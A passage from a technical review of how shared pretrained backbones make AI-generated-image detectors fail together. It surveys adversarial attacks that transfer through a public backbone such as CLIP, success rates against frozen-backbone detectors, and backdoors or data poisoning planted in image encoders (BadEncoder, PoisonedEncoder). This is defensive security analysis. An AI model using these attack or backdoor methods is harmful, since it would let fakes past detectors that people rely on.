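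None of the remaining 26 engines caught every file on every day. But when an alarm from any one engine counted as a detection, 80 of the 325 possible pairs did, as did 1,353 of the 2,600 possible trios. Adding a second or third product therefore greatly improved detection, contrary to Schneier's view that two products are little better than one.

The engines' failures were still far from independent. At worst, 14 of the 26 engines missed the same file on the same day. If each engine had missed 10% of files, independently of the others, the chance of this happening at any point in the study would have been about 1 in 700. Most missed less than 1%, which makes coincidence even less plausible.

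*Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (Cukier, Gashi and colleagues, 2013) repeated the earlier study with 922 files from August 2012 and 42 engines, and found broadly consistent results. Both studies used only malicious files, so they could not measure false alarms, which become more frequent when an alert from any one engine is enough. They also tested only the part of each product that matches files against known signatures. The studies are good evidence that different products detect different malware, but neither compared engines that share a component with engines that do not, so they do not show how much protection is lost when products share one.

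### Monoculture in machine learning

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) gives the monoculture argument a new form, in which the shared system does harm without any attack or unexpected event. In its model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the best remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the next name on the shared list, whereas its own evaluator would have given it an independent ranking.

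Their theorem holds for any level of human accuracy. There is always some higher accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm does better by adopting it, whatever the other firm does, yet both would be better off if neither adopted it. The proof requires that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list is on average better than the second name on that list. It also requires that a firm choosing second does better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking.

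The incentive described in the theorem may well apply to people who build detectors. The theorem itself does not apply directly, because detectors do not compete for images as firms compete for candidates. A builder who picks the most accurate backbone benefits from its accuracy, while much of the harm from failing at the same time as everyone else falls on other people. When Ant International and UESTC compared backbones for the NTIRE contest, for example, each had good reason to choose the one that scored best for its own entry.

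Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) ran the closest test of the argument on machine-learning components in *Picking on the Same Person*. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems with shared components, such as training data or a foundation model, will fail the same individuals more often. They measured this by dividing the observed rate at which all systems fail the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. For the example of two detectors with a correlation of 0.6, this ratio would be 0.064/0.01 = 6.4. As the table above shows, the ratio rises steeply as systems become more accurate, even if r stays the same, so comparing two ratios also requires their error rates.

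The results supported the hypothesis for training data. Sharing it reliably made models fail the same people more often on three datasets from algorithmic fairness research. In experiments with CLIP and the language model RoBERTa, systems that used the same foundation model did not always share more failures. However, training a linear head on a frozen backbone consistently led to more shared failures than fine-tuning did, for both images and text.

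That finding is directly relevant to detectors, since many of them are linear heads on frozen backbones. It fits the idea that fine-tuned copies of a model drift apart. But the experiments measured failures across different tasks, while detectors on the same backbone usually do the same task. The experiments also covered only ordinary errors, not errors caused by an attacker.

If shared data are the more reliable cause of shared failures, developers might hope to get varied models from one dataset. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) worked out when this is possible. Their learner has a single dataset and must produce k accurate models that are rarely all wrong about the same input. If each model had its own independent dataset and was wrong about an input with probability q, all k would be wrong about it with probability qᵏ.

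Whether repeated training on one dataset helps depends on where the errors come from. Some errors come from chance in training, such as the random starting point, and another run can give a different answer. Cohen and colleagues prove that for certain stable learning methods, the chance that all the models are wrong shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. Other errors occur because the data lack the relevant cases, and repeated runs on the same data do not help with those.

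Suppose one kind of input makes up 1 in 1,000 of the population. A random sample of 1,000 examples has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of containing none of that kind, and every model trained on that sample may get such inputs wrong. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 examples. In general, Cohen and colleagues show that keeping the chance of joint failure below γ can require enlarging the dataset by a factor that grows with log(1/γ).

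For detectors, the missing cases might be images from a generator that nobody included in the training set. Retraining is especially unlikely to help with a linear head on a frozen backbone, because the training problem is convex and repeated runs on the same data should produce much the same head. The theorems concern shared datasets and do not cover shared pretrained models. Cohen and colleagues cite *Picking on the Same Person* as support for the hypothesis about foundation models too, which is more than its mixed results justify.

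### How far detectors resemble Windows machines

The core of Geer's argument applies to detectors that share a public backbone. If an attacker finds a weakness in the backbone, a second detector built on it may be a poor backup, just as a second Windows machine would be against an attack on Windows.

But a fooled detector does not go on to attack other detectors. Cascade failure was central to Geer's case, and without it neither the 40% threshold nor Charney's point about Slammer applies. The harm depends on how much content the vulnerable detectors screen. If the share of content screened by detectors built on one backbone fell from 80% to 40%, an attack on that backbone would reach about half as much content. That reduction would be worthwhile and would not require millions of varieties.

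Detectors with the same backbone are also less alike than two copies of Windows. An exploit runs against the same code on every unpatched machine, whereas an adversarial example has to fool heads with different weights, and often backbones that builders have fine-tuned differently. Schneier's observation about firewalls and settings may therefore apply even more strongly here, though these differences are by-products of training rather than deliberate defences.

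Aucsmith's objection about cost is weaker for detectors. Moving a company off Windows could mean rewriting its applications, while a builder who has kept the training images can fit a new linear head to another backbone with fairly little effort. The larger drawbacks are the extra computing needed to run two backbones side by side and any loss of accuracy from using a less capable one.

Schneier's alternative, to rely on one system and guard it well, assumes that someone is guarding it. Microsoft can send a patch to every Windows machine, but a builder who has downloaded CLIP has a fixed copy. Even if OpenAI released a more robust version, its features would differ from the old ones, so each builder would probably have to retrain the head.

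Failure correlations measured on ordinary inputs also do not establish how detectors will behave under deliberate attack. Such a correlation describes only the inputs it was measured on. Knight and Leveson drew their test cases at random, whereas an attacker chooses inputs because they cause failures. Two detectors on the same backbone might rarely miss the same ordinary fakes, because their heads were trained on different data, yet both accept an image that someone has altered to shift the backbone's features.

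## Why a weakness in a backbone can reach the detectors built on it

When a backbone's features shift, the effect on a detector's score depends on the detector's head. For a linear head on a frozen backbone, a short formula gives the exact change in score.

### One backbone, several heads

As before, F(x) stands for the backbone's features for image x, w for the head's weights and b for its offset. Before the sigmoid, the detector's score is w · F(x) + b, and with the usual threshold of 0.5 a positive score means "fake". If an attacker adds a change d to the image, the score moves by

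w · (F(x + d) − F(x))

The offset cancels out. The part in brackets involves only the backbone, so anyone who has downloaded it can calculate the shift in features without knowing the head.

Suppose a backbone outputs two features instead of 768, and an attacker's change to a fake shifts those features by (−3, −1). Three detectors with different heads each gave the original fake a score of 2, or 0.88 after the sigmoid.

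| Head weights | Change in score | New score | After the sigmoid | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | −3.2 | −1.2 | 0.23 | Real |
| (0.8, 0.5) | −2.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 | Real |
| (−1, 3) | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | Fake |

One shift in the features can therefore defeat several heads at once. But heads that share a backbone don't always fail together. For the third head, the two parts of the shift cancel out. The result also depends on the starting score. If the first detector had given the fake a score of 4, the attack would have lowered it to 0.8, still on the "fake" side.

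Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove a general limit on the damage. For a detector with a single score, their result means that the verdict cannot change as long as

‖F(x + d) − F(x)‖ < |w · F(x) + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The third head in the example fails it, since the shift has length 3.16 and the right-hand side is only 0.63, yet its verdict does not change. In one of Nern and colleagues' tests, 42.2% of images were still classified correctly under attack, but only 13.4% met the condition.

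They also measured a backbone's sensitivity before adding any head, as the largest feature shift an attack could cause, averaged over a set of images. One backbone had been trained to resist attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its sensitivity was 1.27 on ImageNet but 53.2 on small pictures of clothing, and a linear head trained on the clothing pictures classified none of them correctly under attack. A backbone that is robust on ordinary photographs may therefore not be robust on the images a detector receives.

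How often real detectors' heads resemble the first two in the table, rather than the third, depends on their training. The heads all learn to separate real images from fakes, so they should point in broadly similar directions, although different training data can push them apart. If they pointed in random directions, an attack on one would barely affect another. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives its average size for random directions as approximately √(2/(πH)), where H is the number of features. For 768 features, this is about 0.03.

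### Gradients and different backbones

If the target uses another backbone, the attacker can no longer calculate the shift in its features. Demontis and colleagues give an approximate account that covers any pair of models. It starts from the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model is about an input. The gradient of the loss lists, for every pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value increases. An attacker who may change the image by a total length of ε does best, to a first approximation, by moving it in the direction of the surrogate's gradient. The target's loss then rises by about

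ε × S × R

S is the length of the target's own gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is to small changes. R is the alignment of the two gradients, the cosine of the angle between them:

R = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

where g₁ is the surrogate's gradient and g₂ is the target's. If R is 1, the attack does as much damage as a white-box attack on the target. If R is 0.3, it does 30% as much, and if R is negative, it makes the target more accurate on that image. Low alignment does not make a sensitive target safe. With S = 10 and R = 0.3, the loss rises by 3ε, which is more than the 2.4ε for a target with S = 4 and R = 0.6.

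The approximation treats the loss as a straight line, so it works best for small changes and smooth models. It also measures the budget as the total length of the change. Most experiments on detectors instead limit the change to each colour value, which slightly alters the definition of alignment. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, which is how much the surrogate's loss varies with the sample of data used to train it. If it varies a lot, the attack may exploit quirks of one training run. The loss of simpler surrogates varies less, and their attacks typically transferred better.

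The formula also applies to two heads on one backbone. A shared backbone can align detectors even when their heads are quite different. For example, the heads (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) have a cosine similarity of only 0.38. Suppose the first feature is ten times as sensitive to small changes in the image as the second, and the two features respond to separate parts of the image. The detectors' gradients are then proportional to (10, 0.2) and (2, 1), and their cosine similarity is 0.90. The first feature dominates both gradients, so a similar change to the image works against both detectors.

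One explanation for why the gradients of different backbones would align is that the models have learned the same fragile patterns from their data.

### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that images contain patterns that help to classify them but that people do not notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, which means that f(x) tends to have the same sign as y. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

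Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model will use both robust and non-robust features. An attacker can then reverse the non-robust features without visibly changing the image.

Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to test whether such features carry information. They altered each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, all the new labels looked wrong. Yet a network trained on these images classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly when the wrong classes were chosen at random. When every image of one class received the same wrong label, so that learning from the visible content would lead to wrong answers, accuracy was still 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. The alterations must therefore have contained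 patterns that also occur in ordinary images of each class.

If two models learn the same non-robust features, an attack on those features should work against both. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on a relabelled dataset made with a ResNet-50. When the same designs were trained normally, adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 most often fooled those that had learned most from the relabelled dataset.

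Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence does not cover every adversarial example. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that do not exploit non-robust features and do not transfer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes such examples as "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural ones, models should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

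The two explanations lead to different predictions for detectors. A blind spot in CLIP's weights would affect detectors built on CLIP, and moving to DINO would remove it. Moving would help less with a fragile pattern in the data, which could affect detectors on both backbones. Many such patterns probably exist in this field, because the traces that reveal a good fake are often invisible to people, and small changes to the pixels may erase them. But the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues tested object recognition, so they do not show how much of a detector's weakness comes from each source.

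### What pretraining passes on

A detector can also acquire non-robust features from its backbone, without learning them from real and fake images. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness*, tested this on seven image-recognition tasks. For each task they trained one network from scratch, one with a new head on a frozen ImageNet backbone, and one in which they fine-tuned the backbone as well. They then ran white-box attacks on each network with a very small budget. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack on four of the tasks:

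| Task | From scratch | New head only | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.6% → 40.2% | 86.5% → 3.4% | 89.8% → 15.7% |
| Flowers | 61.3% → 56.0% | 88.0% → 8.2% | 92.0% → 27.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.4% → 57.3% | 78.5% → 0% | 95.5% → 1.3% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 100% → 99.9% | 59.6% → 0% | 99.9% → 2.9% |

On all seven tasks, both pretrained versions were less accurate under attack than the network trained from scratch, and the version with a frozen backbone was the least accurate. With an attack budget four times as large, the networks trained from scratch also fell below 7% accuracy on five of the seven tasks, so pretraining is not the only source of weakness.

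Fine-tuning might have created the weakness shown in the table, so Zhang and colleagues ran a second experiment to find its source. They made a single pattern that misled the original ImageNet model on most images, and added it to the test images for each task. The pattern clearly reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but hardly affected those trained from scratch. Because Zhang and colleagues made the pattern without using the fine-tuned networks, the weakness it exploited very probably came from the backbone.

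This is close to the situation of an attacker who has only the public backbone. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *As Firm As Their Foundations*, reach a similar conclusion about CLIP, reporting that models built on it for four different tasks share weaknesses that an attacker can find through the public model. (The next section covers how often such attacks succeed against detectors.)

Zhang and colleagues also found that networks tended to lose more accuracy under attack when the images for the new task were less like those in ImageNet. They suggest that when a backbone's meaningful features fit a task poorly, the head has to rely on the backbone's non-robust features. This could affect detectors, because backbones such as CLIP learn to represent what an image shows, while a detector has to judge how it was made. But their measure compares sets of images, and realistic fakes may look much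 like the photographs in the pretraining data, so the finding may not apply to detectors. The average share of accuracy lost to the attack also fell from 81% to 69% as the backbone grew from 43 to 477 megabytes, so the much larger backbones in current detectors may pass on somewhat less weakness.

### What fine-tuning can and cannot remove

Let F′ be the backbone after fine-tuning and G = F′ − F the difference that fine-tuning has made to its features. The attacker's change d then moves the score by

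w · (F(x + d) − F(x)) + w · (G(x + d) − G(x))

The first term is the same as for a frozen backbone. Fine-tuning protects the detector against d only if the second term offsets enough of the first. If the first detector in the earlier example still gave the original fake a score of 2, the second term would have to add back more than 1.2 to keep the verdict at "fake". Ordinary fine-tuning uses no images altered by an attacker, so it doesn't directly train the model to produce such an offset. One may still arise by chance, especially if fine-tuning changes the features a lot.

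The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this picture, since full fine-tuning recovered only part of the robustness that pretraining had cost.

Fine-tuning can also remove a backbone's existing robustness. Nern and colleagues started with backbones trained to resist attacks and compared training only a new head with fine-tuning the whole model. With a backbone trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a linear head for CIFAR-10 classified 70.9% of ordinary images and 42.2% of images under attack correctly. Full fine-tuning raised ordinary accuracy to 94.2% but cut accuracy under attack to 3.9%. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023) suggests that training only the head preserves robustness because it leaves the backbone's robust features undistorted.

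Full fine-tuning had the opposite effect when the backbone was poorly suited to the new images. It raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 63.5% on the clothing pictures, where the robust ImageNet backbone was so sensitive. Fine-tuning can therefore raise or lower robustness. Most public backbones were not trained against attacks, so a builder who fine-tunes one usually has little robustness to lose.

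These accuracy figures all come from white-box attacks on the finished network, so they do not measure how well a detector withstands attacks made using the public backbone. A fine-tuned detector might fail every white-box attack but differ enough from the public model to resist attacks made using that model. Several papers on pretrained models assume or suggest that such attacks still work after fine-tuning. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes that they do, while *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), which concerns models of brain recordings, says only that they may. Of the results above, only Zhang and colleagues' experiment with a single pattern tests this directly, and it used ImageNet backbones much smaller than today's.

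### Are backbones becoming more alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that backbones from different projects are converging on the same representation of the world. If so, replacing one backbone with another may change less than a builder hopes.

The paper compares two models through their nearest neighbours. For each input, it finds the k inputs with the most similar features in each model, then calculates the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. The alignment score is the average of this fraction over all inputs and runs from 0 to 1. (This differs from gradient alignment.) Among 78 image models, those that did well on a varied set of tasks had more similar representations, while weaker models differed more from one another.

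Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for just a few, so training on more tasks narrows the choice. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if one exists. Neural networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the choice further. All three causes apply to large general-purpose backbones.

The evidence for how far convergence has gone is weaker. When Huh and colleagues compared image models with language models on pictures and their captions, the alignment score rose with the models' ability but reached only 0.16. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 with 1,024 picture-caption pairs and ten neighbours, the numbers a later replication used. A score of 0.16 is therefore well above chance, but the models still disagree about most neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this disagreement is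 noise or a real difference.

That replication, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), found that some of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. Some common similarity measures give higher scores to models with more features, even if the models are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours models with more layers. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling which caption belonged to which picture to see what scores arise by chance.

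They applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models. Linear CKA, a measure of overall similarity, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. For nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are similar, but not on how far apart those inputs are, and they present this as a refinement of the hypothesis rather than a refutation.

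Other researchers have since found more agreement between models, or argued that the result depends on the measure. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that 44 image and language models largely share the directions from one input to another, even where they place the inputs differently. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the neighbour measure is one of the weaker criteria for agreement between models.

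Most of this debate is about how similar image models are to language models, but someone choosing between CLIP and DINO is comparing two image models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that models of the same type are substantially more alike than image and language models are. Low similarity scores between image and language models therefore do not show that two image backbones are very different.

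Even a good measure of feature similarity would not show whether two detectors fail together. Gupta and colleagues prove that two models can have different features and exactly the same weaknesses. In a simple case, two backbones output the same two features in opposite orders, and the weights in one detector's head are swapped to match. Both detectors then give every image the same score, so any altered image that fools one also fools the other. The same holds for any reversible linear mixing of the features if the head undoes it.

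Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten networks of the same design, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. Changes to the image that fooled one network fooled the others about as often, or slightly less often. Changes to one network's internal features mostly failed on the others. An attacker who submits images to a detector can change only the image. But these networks had the same design and training data, so the result does not show that attacks would transfer equally well between CLIP and DINO.

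Two backbones can also represent ordinary images similarly and still fail differently. The neighbour score uses only unaltered inputs, so two models could group photographs in the same way while small changes to the pixels shift their features in unrelated directions. Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to models that do well on many tasks, and note that a system built for one task may rely on shortcuts. The faint traces that distinguish a fake from a photograph may be such shortcuts, and two backbones that represent a picture's content similarly may represent those traces differently.

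## Experiments in which the attacker knows the backbone

An attacker who has downloaded a detector's backbone still does not have the detector's head, its training data or any changes made by fine-tuning. Three groups of researchers have measured how much this matters. Two tested general image models, and one tested detectors of AI-generated images.

### General image models

In the earliest of these studies, from 2024, Hu and colleagues attacked more than 20 systems that use CLIP to label every pixel of an image, find objects in it, caption it, or answer questions about it. The attacker had only a public CLIP encoder and could not submit test images to the target. The method alters an image to change the direction of CLIP's features for each part of it, which requires no labels or knowledge of the task.

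With the usual budget of 8/255, the score of one pixel-labelling system, SAN, fell from 54.1 to 6.1 out of 100. Scores fell least in question answering, where the two systems tested kept about two thirds of their original scores on average. Hu and colleagues suggest that such systems partly guess the answer from the wording of the question and so rely less on CLIP's features.

The attack transferred much less well when it was repeated with encoders of the same design that had been trained to classify images instead of matching them to captions. The weakness therefore probably comes more from CLIP's kind of pretraining than from the network's design.

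The attacker did not always need the matching CLIP encoder. Against SAN, an encoder of a different design was much less effective, leaving a score of 30.8, compared with 6.1 for the matching encoder. But the mismatched encoder lowered the scores of all five object detectors that use SAN's encoder design more than the matching one did. Two detectors whose encoders share only a model family may therefore have more vulnerabilities in common than their different weights suggest.

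None of these systems detects fakes, so an attack that scrambles what a picture shows should hurt them more than it hurts a detector that relies on faint traces of how the picture was made.

Arakelyan and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on ordinary image classifiers. They built 352 classifiers on 21 public backbones, of which 19 were convolutional networks and none were trained on captions. The classifiers differed in their task (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, pet breeds or flower species), in how many new layers were added to the backbone (one or three), and in whether training changed the whole backbone or only the new layers. Each classifier in turn was the target, and the others built on the same backbone were the surrogates, which gave about 20,000 comparisons.

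Attacks weakened most when the attacker did not know whether the builder had fine-tuned the whole backbone, and next most when the attacker did not know the training dataset. Not knowing the number of new layers mattered least. Surrogate attacks came close to white-box performance against targets with a frozen backbone but were substantially weaker against fully fine-tuned targets.

Arakelyan and colleagues also tried a simpler "backbone attack", which uses no surrogate head and alters an image to move its features as far as possible from their original values. They report that it outperformed almost all the surrogate attacks and worked whether or not the target's builder had fine-tuned the backbone. It also shifted the targets' output probabilities more than white-box attacks did. They see this as a sign of its strength, but note that unusual shifts in a model's certainty can make altered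 images easier to detect.

The paper's test, which used a single backbone (a ResNet-50), suggests that knowing how the target was trained adds little for an attacker who already has its backbone. One attacker had only the backbone. The other knew the target's dataset, number of new layers and type of training, but not its final weights, and built surrogates from the same public ResNet-50. The first attacker did at least as well on average. Because both attackers had the backbone, the test doesn't support the paper's broader conclusion that having the backbone's weights helps an attacker as much as knowing everything else about the target.

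The published success rates are averages for each backbone:

| Images | Lowest of the 21 backbones | Mean of the 21 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.7% | 62.6% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.4% | 80.0% | 99.0% |
| Flowers | 24.9% | 28.9% | 49.8% |
| Pets | 44.1% | 47.3% | 50.1% |

These rates include images that the target would have misclassified anyway. This could matter a lot for the highest CIFAR figures, which all come from backbones trained to colour black-and-white photographs. A classifier that guesses at random is wrong 90% of the time with ten classes and 99% with 100, almost exactly the rates in the table. The averages don't show whether the attack reduced good classifiers to guessing or the classifiers were poor from the start.

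The claim that these attacks beat strong black-box methods is also weaker than it sounds, because Arakelyan and colleagues allowed the black-box attacker only ten queries per image. They say such methods need between 1,000 and 100,000.

### Detectors with a frozen backbone

In 2026, Musso and colleagues applied the idea to detectors of AI-generated images. They built detectors on three frozen backbones: CLIP, DINOv2 and Swin (a transformer trained on labelled photographs). Each detector had a two-layer head trained on 10,000 real photographs and 10,000 images from a latent diffusion model. The test set contained 9,000 fakes from nine generators and 1,000 real photographs.

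In their attack, the attacker trains a surrogate head on labelled real and fake images, using the same public backbone as the target. The attacker then alters an image until its features, as processed by the surrogate head, move from one class towards the other. Musso and colleagues compared this with two simpler grey-box attacks and with a white-box attack. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that each attack turned into errors:

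| What the attacker uses | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone features only | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Backbone and one surrogate layer | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Backbone and full surrogate head | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| The whole detector (white-box) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Against CLIP and Swin, an attacker with a full surrogate head did practically as well as one who knew the whole detector. The CLIP detector's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.00, so after the attack it scored almost every fake as more real than every photograph.

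The DINOv2 detector held up better, even against the white-box attack, which failed on 38% of images. Musso and colleagues think DINOv2's training deprives attacks of the steep gradients they need, but they did not test this explanation. The detector may be less robust than it looks. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, white-box attacks with a very small budget defeated almost all classifiers with frozen backbones, so the attack on the DINOv2 detector may have missed changes that would have worked. Musso and colleagues plan to look for stronger attacks on DINOv2.

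### Is the backbone enough?

Musso and colleagues conclude that "backbone knowledge alone is sufficient to undermine detector reliability". Only the first row of the table tests this claim as stated, because the other grey-box attackers also had labelled images. With the backbone alone, the attack succeeded on half of the images that the CLIP detector had classified correctly, and the AUROC fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing. This is a serious failure, but the full attack had near-total success.

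The gap likely exists because a detector has only two classes. Pushing a fake's features away from their starting point, without knowing which direction leads to "real", can push them further into "fake". The classifiers of Arakelyan and colleagues had at least ten classes each, so a large shift in almost any direction could produce an error.

The figure of 0.50 may also understate what an attacker can do with only a backbone. The attack in the first row targets the backbone's final output, but Hu and colleagues found that distorting features in every layer did more damage than distorting those in the last layer. Musso and colleagues did not try the every-layer attack on their detectors.

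Labelled images are easy to get, so the need for them is not much of an obstacle in itself. What matters more is how closely the attacker's images resemble the detector's training data. Musso and colleagues varied this for the CLIP detector, along with the attacker's knowledge of augmentation, the random changes (such as cropping and blurring) that a builder makes to training images:

| The attacker's knowledge and data | Success rate |
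|---|---|
| Same training data and augmentation as the detector | 1.00 |
| Same data, augmentation unknown | 0.985 |
| Only 100 real and 100 fake images from the same data | 0.985 |
| The same 200 images, augmentation unknown | 0.96 |
| 20,000 images from other sources | 0.85 |
| 20,000 images from other sources, augmentation unknown | 0.70 |

A small sample of the right data was more useful than a large sample of different data. This fits the earlier account of linear heads, in which the same shift in the features affects heads differently when they point in different directions. The number of layers in the detector's head made little difference, and success was 0.98 or higher with one, two or three layers.

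Even the test in the last row was not very hard for the attacker. The attacker's fakes came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is itself a latent diffusion model, so they probably had much in common with the fakes the detector was trained on. An attacker whose examples came from an unrelated kind of generator might do worse. Musso and colleagues also did not test a small sample and different data together. They ran these variations only on CLIP, where the attack had worked best, so the rate of 0.70 should not be applied to DINOv2.

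The evidence supports a narrower claim, that an attacker who has the backbone and a reasonable set of labelled images can usually fool a detector built on frozen CLIP. Musso and colleagues left fully fine-tuned detectors to future work. This gap is important because most of the leading entries in the NTIRE deepfake contest fine-tuned their backbones. Arakelyan and colleagues found that full fine-tuning weakened their surrogate attacks, which are closer in design to Musso and colleagues' method, but they report that the simple backbone attack still worked.

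### When the attacker has a different backbone

Musso and colleagues also took the images they had altered using one backbone and submitted them to detectors built on the other two:

| Backbone used for the attack | CLIP detector | Swin detector | DINOv2 detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.00 | about 0.56 | 0.08 to 0.10 |
| Swin | about 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.10 |
| DINOv2 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

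For every target, the attack worked best when the attacker used the target's own backbone. When the backbones differed, the attack's success depended heavily on the pair. Images altered using CLIP still fooled a Swin detector more than half the time, and the same was true in reverse, while a DINOv2 detector resisted about nine in ten images altered using either CLIP or Swin.

Musso and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer between CLIP and Swin because the two have similar pretraining objectives, but elsewhere in the paper they contrast CLIP's training on captions with Swin's training on labels. The attacks may instead transfer because both models learned from text or labels supplied by people, whereas DINOv2 learned from images alone. Three backbones are too few to settle the question, especially as they also differ in design. The next section covers a study of 60 detectors.

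Shared training data may account for some of the transfer. The detectors on all three backbones and the surrogate heads learned from the same real and fake images. Against the CLIP detector, an attacker with the right backbone but different data and unknown augmentation succeeded on 70% of the images. An attacker with the wrong backbone, Swin, but the right data and augmentation succeeded on about 56%. A builder who switches to an unusual backbone but trains the head on a popular public dataset may therefore still give an attacker useful information.

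Attacks made using DINOv2 fooled the CLIP detector about three times as often as attacks made using CLIP fooled the DINOv2 detector. In the approximation of Demontis and colleagues, gradient alignment is the same in both directions, so alignment alone cannot explain this difference. The DINOv2 detector may be less sensitive to small changes, which would also fit its resistance to the white-box attack. Difficulty in finding effective changes on DINOv2 cannot explain its resistance to the transferred attacks, because the attacker made those changes using CLIP.

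DINOv2 is the safest of these three backbones to build on in both cases. The attack succeeded against it least often when the attacker had the right backbone, and hardly ever when the attacker had a different one. DINOv3, which many newer detectors use, would need to be tested separately.

### Weaknesses planted before release

All of these attacks exploit weaknesses that the backbone already had when its developer released it. Someone who can tamper with a backbone before builders download it can also plant a new weakness.

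*BadEncoder* (2021) planted a backdoor in an image encoder, so that classifiers built on it gave an answer chosen by the attacker when an image contained a hidden trigger. The method also worked on CLIP. *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) achieved something similar without access to the model itself. The attacker adds images to the unlabelled data used to train the encoder, so that classifiers later built on it misclassify particular images the attacker has chosen.

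Neil Gong, a co-author of both papers, presented some of the results in a talk, *Big Security Issues of Big Foundation Models* (Gong, 2023). A traffic-sign classifier built on a backdoored encoder was correct on 82.3% of ordinary images, compared with 81.8% for one built on the clean encoder, so a builder who checked only ordinary accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor. In the poisoning experiments, the attacker supplied 1% of the pretraining images, and the success rates on three tasks, over ten trials, were 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5.

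Defences had mixed results. One method for detecting backdoored models did little better than guessing on BadEncoder. Further training of the encoder on clean images worked against poisoning without making the encoder less useful, but it required a large set of clean images collected by hand.

The first kind of backdoor reaches a detector only if its builder downloads a tampered copy of the backbone, so getting CLIP directly from OpenAI should prevent it. Poisoned data could reach even the official version, but the experiments poisoned 1% of the training data for a small encoder trained on CIFAR-10. For CLIP, 1% would be 4 million image-caption pairs, although the share needed may well be different at that scale.

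### How flagged models spread

Unsafe public models do end up in other people's software. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face, a large website for sharing models, that a security scanner had flagged. They found references to 3,757 of these models (22.1%) in the code of 5,040 public GitHub repositories. At least 1,239 applications hosted on Hugging Face also referred to a flagged model.

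These models are vulnerable in a different sense from CLIP. The scanner reports three kinds of threat: code that runs on the user's computer when a program loads the model file, unsafe operations that run while the model is in use, and hidden changes to the model's architecture that alter its output when a trigger appears. The third kind is the closest to BadEncoder, but Nguyen and colleagues found none of it among the 289 models whose use they examined in detail. Of those, 237 had the file-loading problem and 59 had unsafe operations, with some having both. The scanner does not cover poisoned training data or susceptibility to adversarial examples, so an unmodified copy of CLIP in a safe file format could pass the scan and still have every weakness that Musso and colleagues exploited.

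The counts also measure exposure rather than damage, because a reference in code does not prove that anyone ran the model. The most frequently referenced model is one that Hugging Face made for testing software. For a subset of the code, Nguyen and colleagues also examined how programs loaded the models. They found 553 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that matched its reported vulnerability, without the relevant safeguard.

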